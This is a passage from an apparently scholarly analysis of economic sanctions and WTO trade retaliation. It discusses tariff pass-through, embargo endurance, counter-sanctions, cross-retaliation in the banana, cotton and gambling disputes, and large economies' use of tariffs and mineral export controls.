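Voters feel the cost later than importers do. In *The Anatomy of Tariff Pass-Through into Consumer Prices*, Amiti, Heise and Weinstein (2026) trace the effect of the 2025 tariffs on prices from the border to the shop. They estimate that a 10% tariff on all imports makes consumer goods about 2.6% more expensive after a year than they would otherwise have been. Prices rise less in shops than at the border because many consumer goods are made domestically and because shop prices also cover transport, rent and wages.

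About two-thirds of the increase comes directly from more expensive imported goods and reaches consumers quickly. The rest comes from American producers, who raise their prices because they pay more for imported materials and face less foreign competition. This part takes nine to twelve months to reach consumers. In July 2026 Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's blog, reported that nearly half of the firms that had paid tariffs still planned to raise prices because of them. A government may therefore find the first months of a tariff fairly easy and face more opposition later, when the target is deciding whether to hold out.

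### Two tests of endurance

The American grain embargo over Afghanistan put the cost on farmers, a concentrated and politically powerful group. In 1980 President Carter blocked the sale of about 17 million tonnes of grain to the Soviet Union, though he honoured an existing agreement to supply 8 million. His administration bought up grain and raised price supports to protect farmers, but many still blamed the embargo for low prices. Ronald Reagan promised during the 1980 campaign to end it and did so in April 1981, while Soviet troops were still in Afghanistan.

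The embargo fits the sceptic's prediction well, but pressure from farmers was not the only reason to drop it. Argentina and other exporters had replaced much of the missing grain, so continuing the embargo would have achieved little. Reagan was still willing to hurt other American exporters, and that December he restricted manufacturers' sales of equipment for the Soviet gas pipeline.

The European Union's sanctions against Russia have lasted much longer. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the EU banned Russian coal, most Russian oil, and many exports to Russia. It did not ban pipeline gas that year, but Russia cut off most of the supply. Much of the cost to the EU therefore came from Russia's response and not directly from the sanctions.

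Forecasts for Germany, which depended heavily on Russian gas, varied widely. In March 2022, economists led by Rüdiger Bachmann estimated that a sudden end to Russian energy imports would cost the country between 0.5% and 3% of GDP. In April the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, published a scenario in which output that year was about 5% below the bank's earlier forecast. The German economy grew in 2022 and shrank by less than 1% in 2023.

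These figures are not directly comparable, because the forecasts measured losses against an economy with normal gas supplies, and Germany might have grown faster with normal supplies. Germany also had time to fill its gas stores before the main pipeline stopped at the end of August, whereas the forecasts assumed a cut-off in the spring. Losses were much larger in industries that use a lot of energy, such as chemicals, than in the economy as a whole. Still, the overall damage was clearly smaller than in the more pessimistic forecasts, mainly because households and firms used less gas and importers found other suppliers.

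Governments also spread the remaining cost. Bruegel, a research institute in Brussels, counted roughly €650 billion that EU governments set aside to help households and firms with energy bills, some of it before the invasion. Germany capped the price of gas for 80% of a household's expected use and left the rest at the market price, so people still saved money by turning down the heating. This aid moved much of the cost from energy bills to present and future taxpayers, who are less likely to organise against the sanctions. Unlike a tariff, an import ban raises no revenue that could pay for such help, so governments had to borrow or find the money elsewhere.

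The EU's voting rules make it more surprising that the sanctions have lasted. Mertens, in *Sanctions, Countersanctions, and Power*, notes that member states must approve EU sanctions unanimously. The main economic sanctions also expire every six months unless the governments agree to renew them, so any one government could have ended them by refusing. The governments kept renewing them, partly by making concessions to reluctant members, such as the exemption for pipeline oil that Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic obtained. A government that vetoed renewal would also have had to defy all its partners, so bargaining for exemptions was easier than ending the sanctions.

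The Russian case shows that democracies can sustain expensive sanctions for years. It is weaker evidence about whether they would do so over an ordinary treaty violation. European governments saw the invasion as a threat to their own security, so they had far more to gain from resisting it than Northland has from readmitting its insurers.

### When the target hits back

Counter-sanctions especially damage a sender's resolve because they often hit exporters who know how to lobby. Mertens examines when targets use them, with data on sanctions that began between 1945 and 2005. He counts a counter-sanction whenever the target sanctions the sender within a year. They are fairly rare, with only 73 in a main sample of more than a thousand imposed sanctions.

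The risk of a counter-sanction depends heavily on the relative size of the two economies. The estimated chance is about 1% when the sender's economy is more than a hundred times larger than the target's, and about 12% when it is less than a third of the target's size. If an international organisation supports the sanction, the chance stays below 2% in both cases.

Mertens offers two explanations. When an organisation supports a sanction, the target has reason to think that other members might join in if it escalates. The support also makes the sanction look more legitimate, so retaliation damages the target's reputation more. In 2015, for instance, the WTO authorised Canada and Mexico to impose more than $1 billion in trade sanctions on the United States over meat labelling. The United States did not retaliate, although its economy was nearly seven times the size of the other two combined.

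However, organisations may prefer to support sanctions that targets were already unlikely to retaliate against. Mertens tries to correct for this and still finds that support protects against retaliation. In a further check that follows the same pairs of states over time, the general benefit of support is no longer statistically clear, but weaker senders still seem to gain from it. The data also end in 2005 and identify retaliation only by its timing, so the exact percentages are less certain than the overall pattern.

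Nzelibe's reasoning also applies to the target, whose government may find a counter-sanction attractive if it protects influential producers. An earlier draft of *The Determinants of Retaliation in International Economic Conflict* (Mertens 2022) gives the example of Russia's 2014 ban on food imports, a response to Western sanctions that was costly for Russian consumers but very profitable for local business elites.

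The threat of retaliation alone can make a sender back down. Mertens cites the EU's plan to charge international flights for their carbon emissions, which it postponed in 2012 after 26 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, threatened to retaliate. Seeking an international organisation's support might reduce this risk, but it takes time, and to get that support the sender may have to accept a weaker sanction or demand less from the target. Mertens suggests that these drawbacks explain why international organisations are involved in only about a quarter of sanctions.

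## Trade retaliation by small or dependent economies

When a small economy wins a case at the WTO, it often has few ways to put pressure on the loser. Raising tariffs makes imports more expensive for its own people, while the lost sales barely hurt a much larger state. It also cannot count on foreign sellers to cut their prices, as Northland's lamp suppliers might.

WTO law partly addresses the harm that retaliation does to the retaliating state. A state that would hurt itself too much by raising tariffs may ask to retaliate in another field, for instance by no longer protecting the other side's copyrights, which is known as cross-retaliation. The two sides then argue before arbitrators about the retaliating state's own losses, which the law of countermeasures ignores. Ecuador, Brazil, and Antigua and Barbuda have all won the right to cross-retaliate over intellectual property, though Brazil's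 was conditional, and none of them has used it.

### From ruling to retaliation

The WTO's Dispute Settlement Understanding sets out the procedure, mainly in Articles 21 and 22:

1. A panel rules that a government has broken a WTO agreement. Either side may appeal.
2. The loser gets a "reasonable period" to comply if it cannot do so at once. The guideline is 15 months at most.
3. If the two sides disagree about whether the loser has complied, a panel decides that too.
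4. If the loser has not complied, the two sides have 20 days to agree on compensation.
5. If they fail, the winner may request permission to retaliate. It has to state an amount and the fields in which it wants to act.
6. If the loser objects, arbitrators review the amount and, where the winner wants to change field, that choice as well. Nobody can appeal their decision.
7. The WTO's members then authorise the retaliation unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it. The winner must stop once the loser complies.

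The text published by the WTO calls retaliation the "last resort". Compensation comes before retaliation but is rare, because the losing party has to offer the same trade benefits to every WTO member (Townsend 2010, *Stretching the Dispute Settlement Understanding*).

The WTO's dispute procedure is slow, and a state that complies late faces no penalty for the delay. Brazil complained about American cotton subsidies in 2002 and did not learn how much it could retaliate until August 2009. One subsidy, called Step 2, continued for 13 months after the deadline for ending it. Brazil asked for one-time retaliation worth $350 million to cover those months, but the arbitrator refused because the United States had since repealed the subsidy. Grossman and Sykes (2011), in *'Optimal' Retaliation in the WTO*, report that trade lawyers call this lack of a penalty for delay the "three-year free pass".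 Since December 2019, the WTO's Appellate Body has also had too few members to hear appeals, so a losing state can stop the process by appealing.

### How much retaliation is "equivalent"

Under Article 22.4, retaliation must be "equivalent" to the harm the breach causes the winner. Arbitrators usually estimate how much more the winner would have sold if the loser had complied, and let the winner block imports of the same value. Subsidy cases have slightly looser standards, but in the cotton case the arbitrator still tied the amount to Brazil's own losses.

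Brazil was only one of many countries harmed by the American cotton subsidies. Using a model of the world cotton market, the arbitrator found that the price would have been 9.38% higher without two of the subsidy programmes. Producers outside the United States were losing $2.905 billion a year, but Brazil grew only 5.1% of their cotton, so its share came to $147.3 million. A similar calculation for American export credit guarantees, which help foreign buyers borrow to pay for American goods, added $147.4 million.

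The total of $294.7 million was about a ninth of the $2.681 billion that Brazil had requested. It was also only about 8% of the average of $3.55 billion a year that American cotton growers had received from their government since 2000, according to Grossman and Sykes. The penalty could have grown if other cotton producers had brought their own cases. Benin and Chad took part in Brazil's case as third parties but never sought to retaliate, and they imported so little from the United States that their tariffs would hardly have mattered.

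This rule limits L, the loss from the sanction, to roughly the sender's own injury, even if G, the gain from the breach, is much larger. Retaliating in a different field does not raise the limit, so Ecuador may suspend copyright instead of raising tariffs, but only up to the same dollar amount. Cross-retaliation can, however, reduce c, the cost to the sender, which makes the sanction more believable. It may also direct the loss at firms with more influence over the target's government.

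### When a state may change field

Under Article 22.3, a state should first retaliate in the sector where the breach occurred. All goods count as one sector, so a government that has lost banana sales can put tariffs on cheese or cars without special permission. If retaliating within the sector is not "practicable or effective", the state may turn to other sectors under the same agreement. To move to a different agreement, such as from goods to intellectual property, it must also show that "the circumstances are serious enough". It must consider how important the affected trade is to it and the wider economic consequences of retaliating.

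Ecuador and the European Communities (EC), as the EU was then called at the WTO, disagreed about who decides whether these conditions hold. Ecuador said the injured state does, because the text refers to what "that party considers". The EC wanted Ecuador to prove each point with objective evidence. The arbitrators rejected both positions in their decision, printed in the WTO's *Dispute Settlement Reports 2000* (2002). The injured state has some discretion, but arbitrators check whether it considered the necessary facts objectively and could plausibly have reached its conclusion. The state objecting to the retaliation has to show that the injured state did not meet this standard. The United States had the same burden in its dispute with the EU over subsidies to Boeing. The journalist Raja reported that the arbitrators found the United States had not shown that the EU failed to follow Article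 22.3.

"Practicable" mainly means that there is enough trade in the field to use up the permitted amount of retaliation. "Effective" concerns whether the retaliation can put pressure on the target. In the cotton case, the arbitrator accepted that retaliation may be ineffective if it harms the sender more than the target.

### Ecuador and the banana dispute

Ecuador was the world's largest banana exporter, and the EC's import rules favoured bananas from former European colonies and the companies that traded them. Ecuador joined the WTO in January 1996 and challenged the rules with four other countries the following month, according to USTR's *Regime for the Importation, Sale and Distribution of Bananas*. They won, but in 1999 a panel found that the EC's revised rules still broke WTO law.

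In November 1999 Ecuador asked to retaliate by $450 million a year. It wanted to restrict European wholesalers and stop protecting European performers' and record producers' rights, industrial designs, and geographical indications (protected names such as Champagne). It later put the total damage to its economy at $1 billion, but the arbitrators would not consider more than its original request. Ecuador also tried to reserve the right to impose tariffs later. The arbitrators refused, saying that a state could hardly call tariffs unworkable while keeping them in reserve for the same losses.

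In March 2000 the arbitrators set the amount of retaliation at $201.6 million. They largely agreed with Ecuador about self-harm, reasoning that retaliation may hurt a state more than its target when the state depends heavily on imports from that target. In that situation, it was enough for the state to consider which field would be "least harmful" to itself. Ecuador's factories needed European machinery and materials, and Ecuador bought too little of them for a tariff to trouble European exporters. The arbitrators still expected Ecuador to use tariffs on consumer goods and restrictions on wholesalers first. It could then suspend intellectual property rights for the rest of the $201.6 million.

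The WTO's members authorised the retaliation on 18 May 2000, but Ecuador never carried it out. Suspending copyright is harder than raising a tariff, because the government has to change its law, find someone to make the copies, and count their value against the limit. The arbitrators warned that other countries would still have to keep out unlicensed copies, so Ecuador could sell its copies only to its own population of about 12 million.

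Ecuador and the EC settled in April 2001. Ecuador gave up its right to retaliate, and according to a later WTO document, the EC agreed to adjust its import quotas and move to a tariff-only system from 2006. The new tariff led to more litigation in 2007, and the parties didn't reach a lasting agreement until December 2009.

The 2001 settlement is weak evidence that Ecuador's threat worked, because the United States, home to large banana companies, was pursuing the same complaint. According to the European Commission's record of the case, the United States obtained permission in April 1999 to retaliate by $191.4 million. Unlike Ecuador, it imposed the retaliatory tariffs, and it settled with the EC in the same month as Ecuador. Ecuador may have gained mostly from American pressure.

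### Brazil and the cotton dispute

Brazil was a harder case for the arbitrators because it was a large developing economy that imported $18.7 billion in American goods. A penalty of $294.7 million was less than 2% of that trade. Brazil nevertheless wanted to cross-retaliate, arguing that tariffs on most of these imports would hurt its own economy.

The arbitrator rejected the approach taken in Ecuador's case. A state that wanted to retaliate in another field had to show that retaliation in the original field was not practicable or effective, not merely that the other field would be least harmful to itself. Northland could therefore suspend Southland's patents if tariffs would badly hurt Northland, but not simply because suspending patents would hurt it less.

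The arbitrator reviewed Brazil's imports from the United States to decide how much Brazil could retaliate with tariffs. It excluded machinery, materials and other inputs, because suppliers often tailor them to a particular buyer. It also let Brazil leave out some important consumer goods, such as cars and books. For other sensitive categories, including food and medicine, it assumed that Brazil would struggle to find other suppliers if the United States supplied more than 20% of Brazil's imports in a category.

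That left at least $409.7 million in goods that Brazil could tax at tolerable cost, more than enough for a penalty of $294.7 million. The arbitrator therefore limited Brazil to tariffs for the time being. But the permitted amount varied each year with American use of the export credit guarantees. If that amount rose above the threshold, which would grow with Brazil's imports, Brazil could suspend intellectual property or services obligations for the excess.

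The law firm White & Case criticised the decision for making it harder for states to seek compliance without harming their own economies. It also warned that the United States could adjust its subsidies to keep Brazil below the threshold forever. That did not happen. American use of the guarantees had already grown, and Brazil calculated that for 2010 it could impose $829 million in retaliation, including $238 million in areas other than trade in goods.

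In March 2010 Brazil published a list of 102 American products, including cotton and cars, that would face higher tariffs from 7 April. It also published a draft plan to suspend some patents and copyrights. The United States made an offer days before the tariffs were due, and Brazil held off. Under the resulting deal, the United States changed the credit guarantees and agreed to pay $147.3 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton farmers until Congress passed a new farm law. The arbitrator had set exactly that yearly amount for the other cotton subsidies. The payments stopped in 2013. In October 2014 the United States paid a final $300 million, and Brazil ended the case and gave up its right to retaliate.

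Townsend had argued that cross-retaliation would not have persuaded Congress to change its farm programmes, and that arbitrators should allow it only to states that import little from the violator. He was largely right about Congress, which kept the main subsidies until the 2014 farm law replaced them with another form of support. But the American government still chose to pay Brazil rather than face its sanctions. It is unclear from the settlement how much Brazil's plan for patents and copyrights added to the pressure, because tariffs made up most of the threat.

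For the sender, cash has an advantage over retaliation. Brazil's consumers paid no extra tariffs, and its farmers received money that tariffs would not have brought them. Because Brazil was paid, it did not simply forgive the breach, which is the danger when both sides would rather negotiate. However, a violator that values its breach highly enough can pay instead of complying, and the other countries it has harmed get nothing.

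### Antigua and the gambling dispute

Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean state with fewer than 100,000 people, had built up an industry of gambling websites that served American customers. The United States prosecuted people who ran such sites. In 2003 Antigua complained to the World Trade Organization that this broke American commitments on trade in services, and it won a partial victory. In 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that the United States could restrict online gambling to protect public morals, but found that the United States had not shown that it applied the same restrictions to American companies taking bets on horse races.

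Antigua asked to retaliate against the United States by $3.443 billion a year, several times the size of its economy. The United States put the harm at $500,000. In December 2007 the arbitrators set the annual amount at $21 million. Two of the arbitrators assumed that the United States could have complied just by opening remote betting on horse races to Antiguan companies, so they counted only the business Antigua had lost in that market. The third disagreed with this assumption.

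The breach concerned services, so Antigua would normally have had to retaliate in services first. But its economy depended on tourism and on American transport, insurance and communications services. Restricting those services would have raised costs for Antiguan businesses and households while barely affecting the United States. Tariffs on goods had the same problem, because Antigua imported much of what it consumed from the United States and made little itself. The arbitrators accepted that neither option was practicable or effective and allowed Antigua to suspend intellectual property rights.

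In January 2013 the WTO's members authorised the retaliation, and Antigua announced plans for a website that would sell American films, music or software without paying the owners. The site would have saved its users money instead of making imports more expensive. The American government called the plan state-authorised piracy and said that it would discourage foreign investment and harm the chances of a settlement. Losing investment could make such a sanction expensive for a small country that wants foreign companies to bring their technology, even if it saves consumers money. The United States could also have withdrawn trade preferences that it gave Antigua voluntarily. That would have been retorsion, so Antigua could not easily have challenged it.

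Antigua never opened the website. In 2018 it told other WTO members that its losses had reached $315 million ($21 million a year for 15 years). By the middle of the 2020s, no settlement or retaliation had become public. The United States had compensated larger trading partners for withdrawing its gambling commitment. Townsend mentions new trade concessions to the EU, which had not brought the case but had a much bigger market to bargain with.

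The amounts and outcomes in the three disputes compare as follows:

| Injured state | Amount requested per year | Amount allowed per year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecuador | $450 million | $201.6 million | Settlement on import rules in 2001, new litigation in 2007 |
| Brazil | $2.681 billion | $294.7 million at first | Yearly payments from 2010, final payment in 2014 |
| Antigua and Barbuda | $3.443 billion | $21 million | No public settlement |

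Three cases are too few to show how well cross-retaliation works, but they fit the view that being allowed to use a less self-damaging sanction helps a state most when it already has another credible threat. Brazil could have imposed its tariffs on consumer goods whatever happened to its plan for patents, while Antigua had no such alternative.

### What it costs to buy elsewhere

The cotton arbitrator's question about other suppliers is useful well beyond trade law. It also decided whether Northland's households would notice the lamp tariff.

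Suppose a state imposes a tariff high enough to stop $100 million of imports from the target, and its buyers get the same quantity from the next-cheapest supplier. The target's firms would have earned a profit of 10% on these sales and cannot sell the goods to anyone else. The yearly losses are then:

| Extra cost of the next-cheapest supplier | Sender's loss | Target's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 million | $10 million |
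| 10% | $10 million | $10 million |
| 30% | $30 million | $10 million |

The sanction hurts the sender more than the target once the extra cost exceeds the target's profit margin. If the target's firms can sell half the goods to other customers at the old price, their loss falls to $5 million, and the sender loses more than the target at any extra cost above 5%. Small economies tend to do badly on both counts because they often depend on one large neighbour for supplies, and that neighbour can easily replace them as customers.

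The table leaves out losses further along the production chain. If a factory cannot run without a part that only the target makes, the sender loses the factory's output as well as the price difference. Such losses are the best argument for the arbitrator's decision to exclude inputs. Grossman and Sykes accept that some inputs are hard to replace but doubt that all are. They suggest that the arbitrator may have been responding to politics, since tariffs on inputs hurt organised producers. They see no reason to think tariffs on consumer goods are generally more effective than tariffs on inputs.

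They also call the 20% test "quite arbitrary". The arbitrator never explained the figure and said that it might not suit other cases. Current market share is a poor guide to who else could supply a product and at what price. The United States might provide 60% of a country's wheat imports, but if Canada and Argentina have grain to spare at about the same price, a tariff on American wheat costs the country very little. It might provide only 5% of the country's medical equipment, including a spare part that no other company makes. The test would shield the wheat from tariffs but not the spare part. White & Case, arguing from the complainant's side, similarly notes that alternatives vary from product to product.

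A better test would measure how much more the next supplier would charge, how much it could deliver, and how soon. These facts are harder to establish than a market share, and the sender has a reason to exaggerate its difficulties when it wants permission to retaliate in a different field. The 20% rule at least uses a number both sides can check.

### How linking fields can backfire

Cross-retaliation can weaken the protection that an existing threat provides, even though it seems to give an injured state more ways to punish. Suppose Northland and Southland have one treaty on trade and another on patents. Southland would gain €30 million by breaking the trade treaty and €10 million by breaking the patent treaty. Northland can answer a trade breach with a sanction that costs Southland €20 million, and a patent breach with one that costs it €15 million. If Northland keeps the two separate,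 Southland breaks the trade treaty but respects the patent treaty. If Northland instead imposes both sanctions for any breach, Southland breaks both treaties, because it gains €40 million and loses only €35 million.

Now Northland threatens to impose both sanctions if Southland breaks either treaty. Southland can expect to lose €35 million whether it breaks one or both, so if it cheats at all, it will break both, gaining €40 million and coming out €5 million ahead. Northland then loses the patent treaty as well. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston pointed out in 1990 that a firm that expects punishment in every market where it competes has no reason to cheat in only one.

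Linking works if the sanction in the second field exceeds what is needed to deter violations there by enough to cover the shortfall in the first. If the patent sanction cost Southland €25 million, the combined loss would be €45 million, and Southland would comply with both treaties. WTO rules limit the amount of retaliation, which reduces the danger of a wider breakdown but also prevents a small state from adding much pressure from another field.

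## Trade retaliation by large economies

Unlike Antigua, the United States, the European Union and China buy so much from foreign firms that a tariff on a few well-chosen products can cause those firms serious losses. These economies can also often find other suppliers or get existing ones to lower their prices. Costly trade retaliation should therefore work for them if it works for any economy.

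Whether it has worked depends on what retaliation is for, and trade lawyers disagree about that.

### Ending the breach or restoring the bargain

On the compliance view, retaliation is meant to end the breach, so it fails if the breach continues. On the rebalancing view, a trade agreement is an exchange of market access. If one government takes back some of the access it promised, the other may take back the same amount, which makes the bargain fair again, though at a lower level of trade. On this view, retaliation has not necessarily failed if the breach lasts for years.

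A stronger version of the rebalancing view is based on the idea of "efficient breach" in contract law. The law professors Warren Schwartz and Alan Sykes argued in 2002 that a government should be free to break a promise if keeping it would cost the government more than the breach would cost the other side, provided that it compensates the other side. Suppose shutting out Northland's insurers is worth €150 million a year to Southland, rather than the earlier €30 million, and still costs Northland €100 million. If Southland pays Northland €100 million in cash, Southland is €50 million ahead and Northland is no worse off.

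Retaliation compensates the injured country less well than cash, however. A tariff that costs Southland €100 million might bring Northland only €20 million. Southland would still gain €50 million from the breach and so continue it, while Northland would be €80 million worse off. Together they would be €30 million worse off than if Southland had kept the treaty.

The WTO's Dispute Settlement Understanding contains support for both views. Article 22.1 states that retaliation is temporary and that full compliance is preferable, and Article 3.7 makes withdrawal of the unlawful measure the usual first aim of dispute settlement. John Jackson, a leading scholar of trade law, also pointed to Article 26, which states that a government has no obligation to withdraw a measure that harms another member without breaking any rule. That statement would be almost unnecessary if a government could always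 keep an unlawful measure and accept retaliation instead.

The best evidence for rebalancing is the rule that retaliation must be equivalent to the winner's loss, because a penalty meant to force compliance should exceed the violator's gain, whatever the winner has lost. Article 22.8 also allows retaliation to end when the two sides reach a "mutually satisfactory solution", and such solutions have not always ended the breach. Supporters of the compliance view can reply that a limit on a penalty does not determine its purpose, just as a speeding fine with a legal maximum is still a penalty rather than a fee.

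*WTO Retaliation* (Limenta, 2017) finds that arbitrators disagree about the purpose of retaliation. Some say it is to induce compliance, while others say that this is not the only purpose. Limenta argues that retaliation has several purposes, including pushing the two sides toward a settlement. This view fits the treaty text, but it makes failure harder to recognise, because almost any deal then counts as a success. The book's foreword adds that governments often negotiate these deals in private and that the deals may affect other WTO members, particularly developing countries.

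Governments' choice of targets supports the view that retaliation is meant to induce compliance. Following earlier work by Gregory Shaffer and Daniel Ganin, Froese (2024) notes in *Negative Reciprocity* that governments concentrate their tariffs on a few politically influential exporters. A government that only wanted to restore the balance could spread a small tariff over many goods.

The two views also imply different reasons for carrying out a threat that hurts the sender. A sender seeking compliance accepts a loss now in the hope of ending the breach, while one seeking balance needs to gain from the retaliation itself. A large economy can sometimes gain when foreign suppliers cut their prices in response, but it then has less reason to press for an end to the breach.

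### Threats that worked before retaliation began

In March 2002 President George W. Bush put tariffs of up to 30% on many kinds of imported steel for three years. He called them safeguards, the temporary protection that WTO rules allow against a sudden rise in imports. The EU and seven other WTO members complained, and in November 2003 the Appellate Body ruled the tariffs unlawful.

Safeguards have their own rules on retaliation, which allowed the EU to act within weeks without going through Article 22. It had prepared tariffs on about $2.2 billion of American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida and textiles from the Carolinas. Florida had decided the 2000 presidential election, and Bush faced re-election in 2004. He lifted the steel tariffs on 4 December 2003, days before the EU's tariffs would have started and more than a year before his own were due to expire.

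The timing suggests that the threat mattered, but Bush also had domestic reasons to lift the tariffs. American manufacturers that used steel had complained for months about higher costs, and Bush said that the tariffs had achieved their purpose. The European list added fruit growers and textile firms to an existing lobby against the tariffs.

The dispute over meat labels ended similarly. An American law required shops to label meat with where the animal was born, raised and slaughtered. American meat companies found it cheaper to avoid foreign animals than to keep them separate, so Canadian and Mexican farmers lost sales. On 7 December 2015, arbitrators set the permitted retaliation at C$1.055 billion a year for Canada and US$228 million a year for Mexico. Congress repealed the requirement for beef and pork on 18 December, three days before the WTO's members formally authorized the retaliation.

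Canada had published a long list of farm and factory goods that would face tariffs, but it never had to impose them. The threat therefore cost Canadian consumers nothing, although the repeal came seven years after Canada's first complaint. American meat companies also wanted the repeal, and the House of Representatives had already voted for it in June. Froese warns that the relief may be temporary, because livestock groups have since pushed for stricter labels.

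### Tariffs that rose every month

The United States used to tax companies less on export income if they sold through subsidiaries called foreign sales corporations. The WTO ruled that this was an export subsidy, and then ruled against the law that replaced it. Arbitrators allowed the EU to retaliate against $4.043 billion of trade a year. They based this figure on the value of the whole subsidy, not on the EU's losses, because WTO rules treat export subsidies more strictly than other breaches. The limit was therefore much looser than in Brazil's cotton case.

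The EU started its tariffs at 5% in March 2004 and added one percentage point each month, although it could have imposed tariffs of 100%. Froese notes that it chose goods that would not disrupt European investment. If trade stayed the same, the tariffs would cost about $200 million a year at 5% and about $570 million at the 14% they reached in December. European buyers had time to find other suppliers, and American exporters could see what each month of delay would cost them. The increases were automatic, so the EU would have needed a new decision to stop them.

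Congress repealed the tax break in October 2004, and the EU suspended its tariffs from January 2005. But the new law let some companies keep the benefit under existing contracts. The EU won another ruling and announced that its tariffs would return in May 2006. Congress removed the exemptions for those contracts that month.

This is probably the clearest case of imposed retaliation leading to compliance. But Congress made compliance easier for itself, since the 2004 law also gave American manufacturers a large new tax cut that replaced much of the money they lost when the unlawful subsidy ended.

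### Retaliation that did not lift a ban

The EU bans beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. In 1998 the WTO ruled that the EU had not justified the ban with a proper risk assessment. The EU kept the ban, and in July 1999 the United States put 100% tariffs on $116.8 million worth of European goods, including Roquefort cheese and truffles. Canada won the right to retaliate by C$11.3 million a year.

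According to Froese, the American tariffs did not change European opinion about hormones. The EU still bans beef from hormone-treated cattle, but in 2009 it agreed to let in more beef from untreated cattle duty-free, and the United States began to lift its tariffs. Canada settled through its 2016 trade agreement with the EU. That agreement gave Canadian ranchers a duty-free quota of 64,950 tonnes, enough to make raising cattle without hormones for the European market worthwhile.

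The retaliation failed to make the European Union comply, but it did better as a way to rebalance trade, because the United States withdrew trade benefits equal to its loss and later exchanged the tariffs for access to the European market. But American ranchers gained nothing from the tariff on Roquefort during the ten years before the deal.

The United States could easily maintain these tariffs because American shoppers could buy other cheese, so the tariffs did little harm at home and no strong lobby demanded their removal. But the EU could also easily resist them, because $116.8 million was trivial for an economy of its size. European governments could be almost certain that the United States would retaliate and still prefer to keep a popular ban.

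### Froese's review of authorised retaliation

Froese reviews 26 disputes that reached the stage of retaliation under Article 22. The United States was the violator in 18 of them. He sorts most of the disputes by how well retaliation worked:

| Froese's assessment | Number | Disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Did not bring compliance | 5 | Brazilian and Canadian aircraft subsidies (2), music copyright, Antigua's gambling case, washing machines |
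| Mixed | 7 | Beef hormones (2), Canadian dairy, Japanese apples, softwood lumber (3) |
| Worked | 11 | Bananas, export tax subsidies, a 1916 American anti-dumping law (2), payments to American firms from anti-dumping duties (2), calculation of anti-dumping duties, cotton, Boeing and Airbus subsidies (2), meat labels |
| Not placed in a group | 3 | Tuna labels, steel pipes for oil wells, anti-dumping duties on Chinese goods |

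In an appendix, he counts retaliation as a factor in the resolution of 19 disputes and not in six, with one still pending. The 19 include all seven mixed cases, in which retaliation might have been only a background threat, so "a factor in the resolution" is a generous test.

Not all of the 11 successes ended in compliance. In seven, the United States dropped or repealed the offending rule or practice. Of the other four, Brazil accepted money to settle the cotton dispute, the banana settlement led to more litigation, and the two aircraft cases ended in a truce that let both sides continue to support their manufacturers. Froese calls the retaliation over payments to American firms largely symbolic, with only $27.8 million for the EU and $11 million a year for Canada. Congress still agreed to repeal the law, so it is doubtful that the cost of the tariffs persuaded it.

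He describes all 26 as cases of authorised retaliation, but his appendix marks the authorisation as suspended in 11, usually because the parties were negotiating. He also sets no fixed standard for deciding that retaliation was a factor. His review shows that retaliation often accompanies a settlement, but provides much less evidence about how many settlements would have happened anyway.

In each of the failed cases, the target had little reason to fear retaliation. Canada and Brazil traded too little with each other for tariffs to matter, Antigua would have hurt itself more than it hurt the United States, and South Korea chose not to provoke the Trump administration over washing machines.

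### The threats that never become sanctions

A record of imposed sanctions may make threats look less effective than they are. As Drezner (2003) explains in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, a target that would rather concede than suffer a sanction has a reason to concede before the sanction starts. Most successes should therefore come at the threat stage, and the targets that go on to suffer sanctions are mainly those that had already decided to resist.

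Suppose senders make 100 threats, and half the targets comply immediately. Senders drop the threat against 20 of the others and impose sanctions on the remaining 30, nine of which then comply. Someone who studies only imposed sanctions would find a success rate of 30%, although 59 of the 100 threats led to compliance.

Counting only imposed sanctions can also hide failed threats. If only five of 100 targets comply immediately and senders back down against 65, the same 30 sanctions with nine successes bring the total to only 14 successful threats. The record of imposed sanctions is identical in the two cases. To tell the cases apart, a researcher has to count the threats, including those that governments made in private or quietly abandoned.

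Froese's review avoids some of this problem because it includes disputes that ended before any tariff took effect. It still leaves out the steel dispute, which did not go through Article 22, and losing governments that complied earlier, as most do. Fear of retaliation may explain some of that early compliance, but so may respect for the rules or a wish to win the next case.

### Retaliation without a ruling

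Since 2018 large economies have increasingly retaliated without waiting for the WTO. That year the United States put tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium, citing national security. Canada, Mexico, the EU, China and Turkey responded with tariffs of their own, many of them on products from Republican districts. Froese cites an estimate that Republican candidates lost about five seats in the 2018 elections because of this retaliation. He also cites research finding that governments have to balance accurate political targeting against harm to their own economies.

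Froese argues that the governments that retaliated got better deals. The United States lifted its metal tariffs on Canada and Mexico in 2019 and agreed in 2021 to admit a quota of European metals tariff-free. South Korea, which did not retaliate, accepted a hard limit on its steel exports to the United States at 70% of their earlier level. But South Korea avoided the steel tariffs from the start, while the EU waited more than three years for relief. Japan did not retaliate either, and in 2022 it got a steel quota similar to the EU's. China, Turkey and Russia retaliated and got no such deal.

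The trade conflict that began in 2025 is a larger test, although most of the American tariffs and the responses to them were again made outside WTO procedure. It can show how governments weigh harm to themselves, but it is weaker evidence about retaliation that the WTO has authorised. The legal basis of the American tariffs has also changed. The US Supreme Court struck down several of them in February 2026, and that November the administration proposed new ones on 14 trading partners under a domestic trade law, as Világgazdaság's *Megjött Von der Leyenék válasza Trump újabb vámfenyegetésére* (2026) reports.

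### China's tariffs and mineral controls

China at first matched the American tariffs. In April 2025 the United States announced an extra 34% on Chinese goods, and China announced 34% on American goods. Within days both rates rose to 84% and then to 125%. China then said it would ignore further increases, because American goods could no longer sell in China at those tariff rates. It also exempted some products that were hard to replace, including certain medicines and microchips. In May the two governments agreed to keep 10 percentage points of these tariffs and suspend another 24.

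That April, the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, conceded that the American tariffs would hurt China but insisted that the sky would not fall. It was not referring to harm from China's own tariffs.

Export controls on minerals gave China a cheaper way to retaliate. In April 2025 it began to require licences for exports of seven rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars, wind turbines and weapons. China refines 91% of the world's magnet rare earths, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). China earns very little from these exports compared with its other trade, but a car factory may have to stop without them, so the gap between the target's loss and China's is much wider than with an ordinary tariff.

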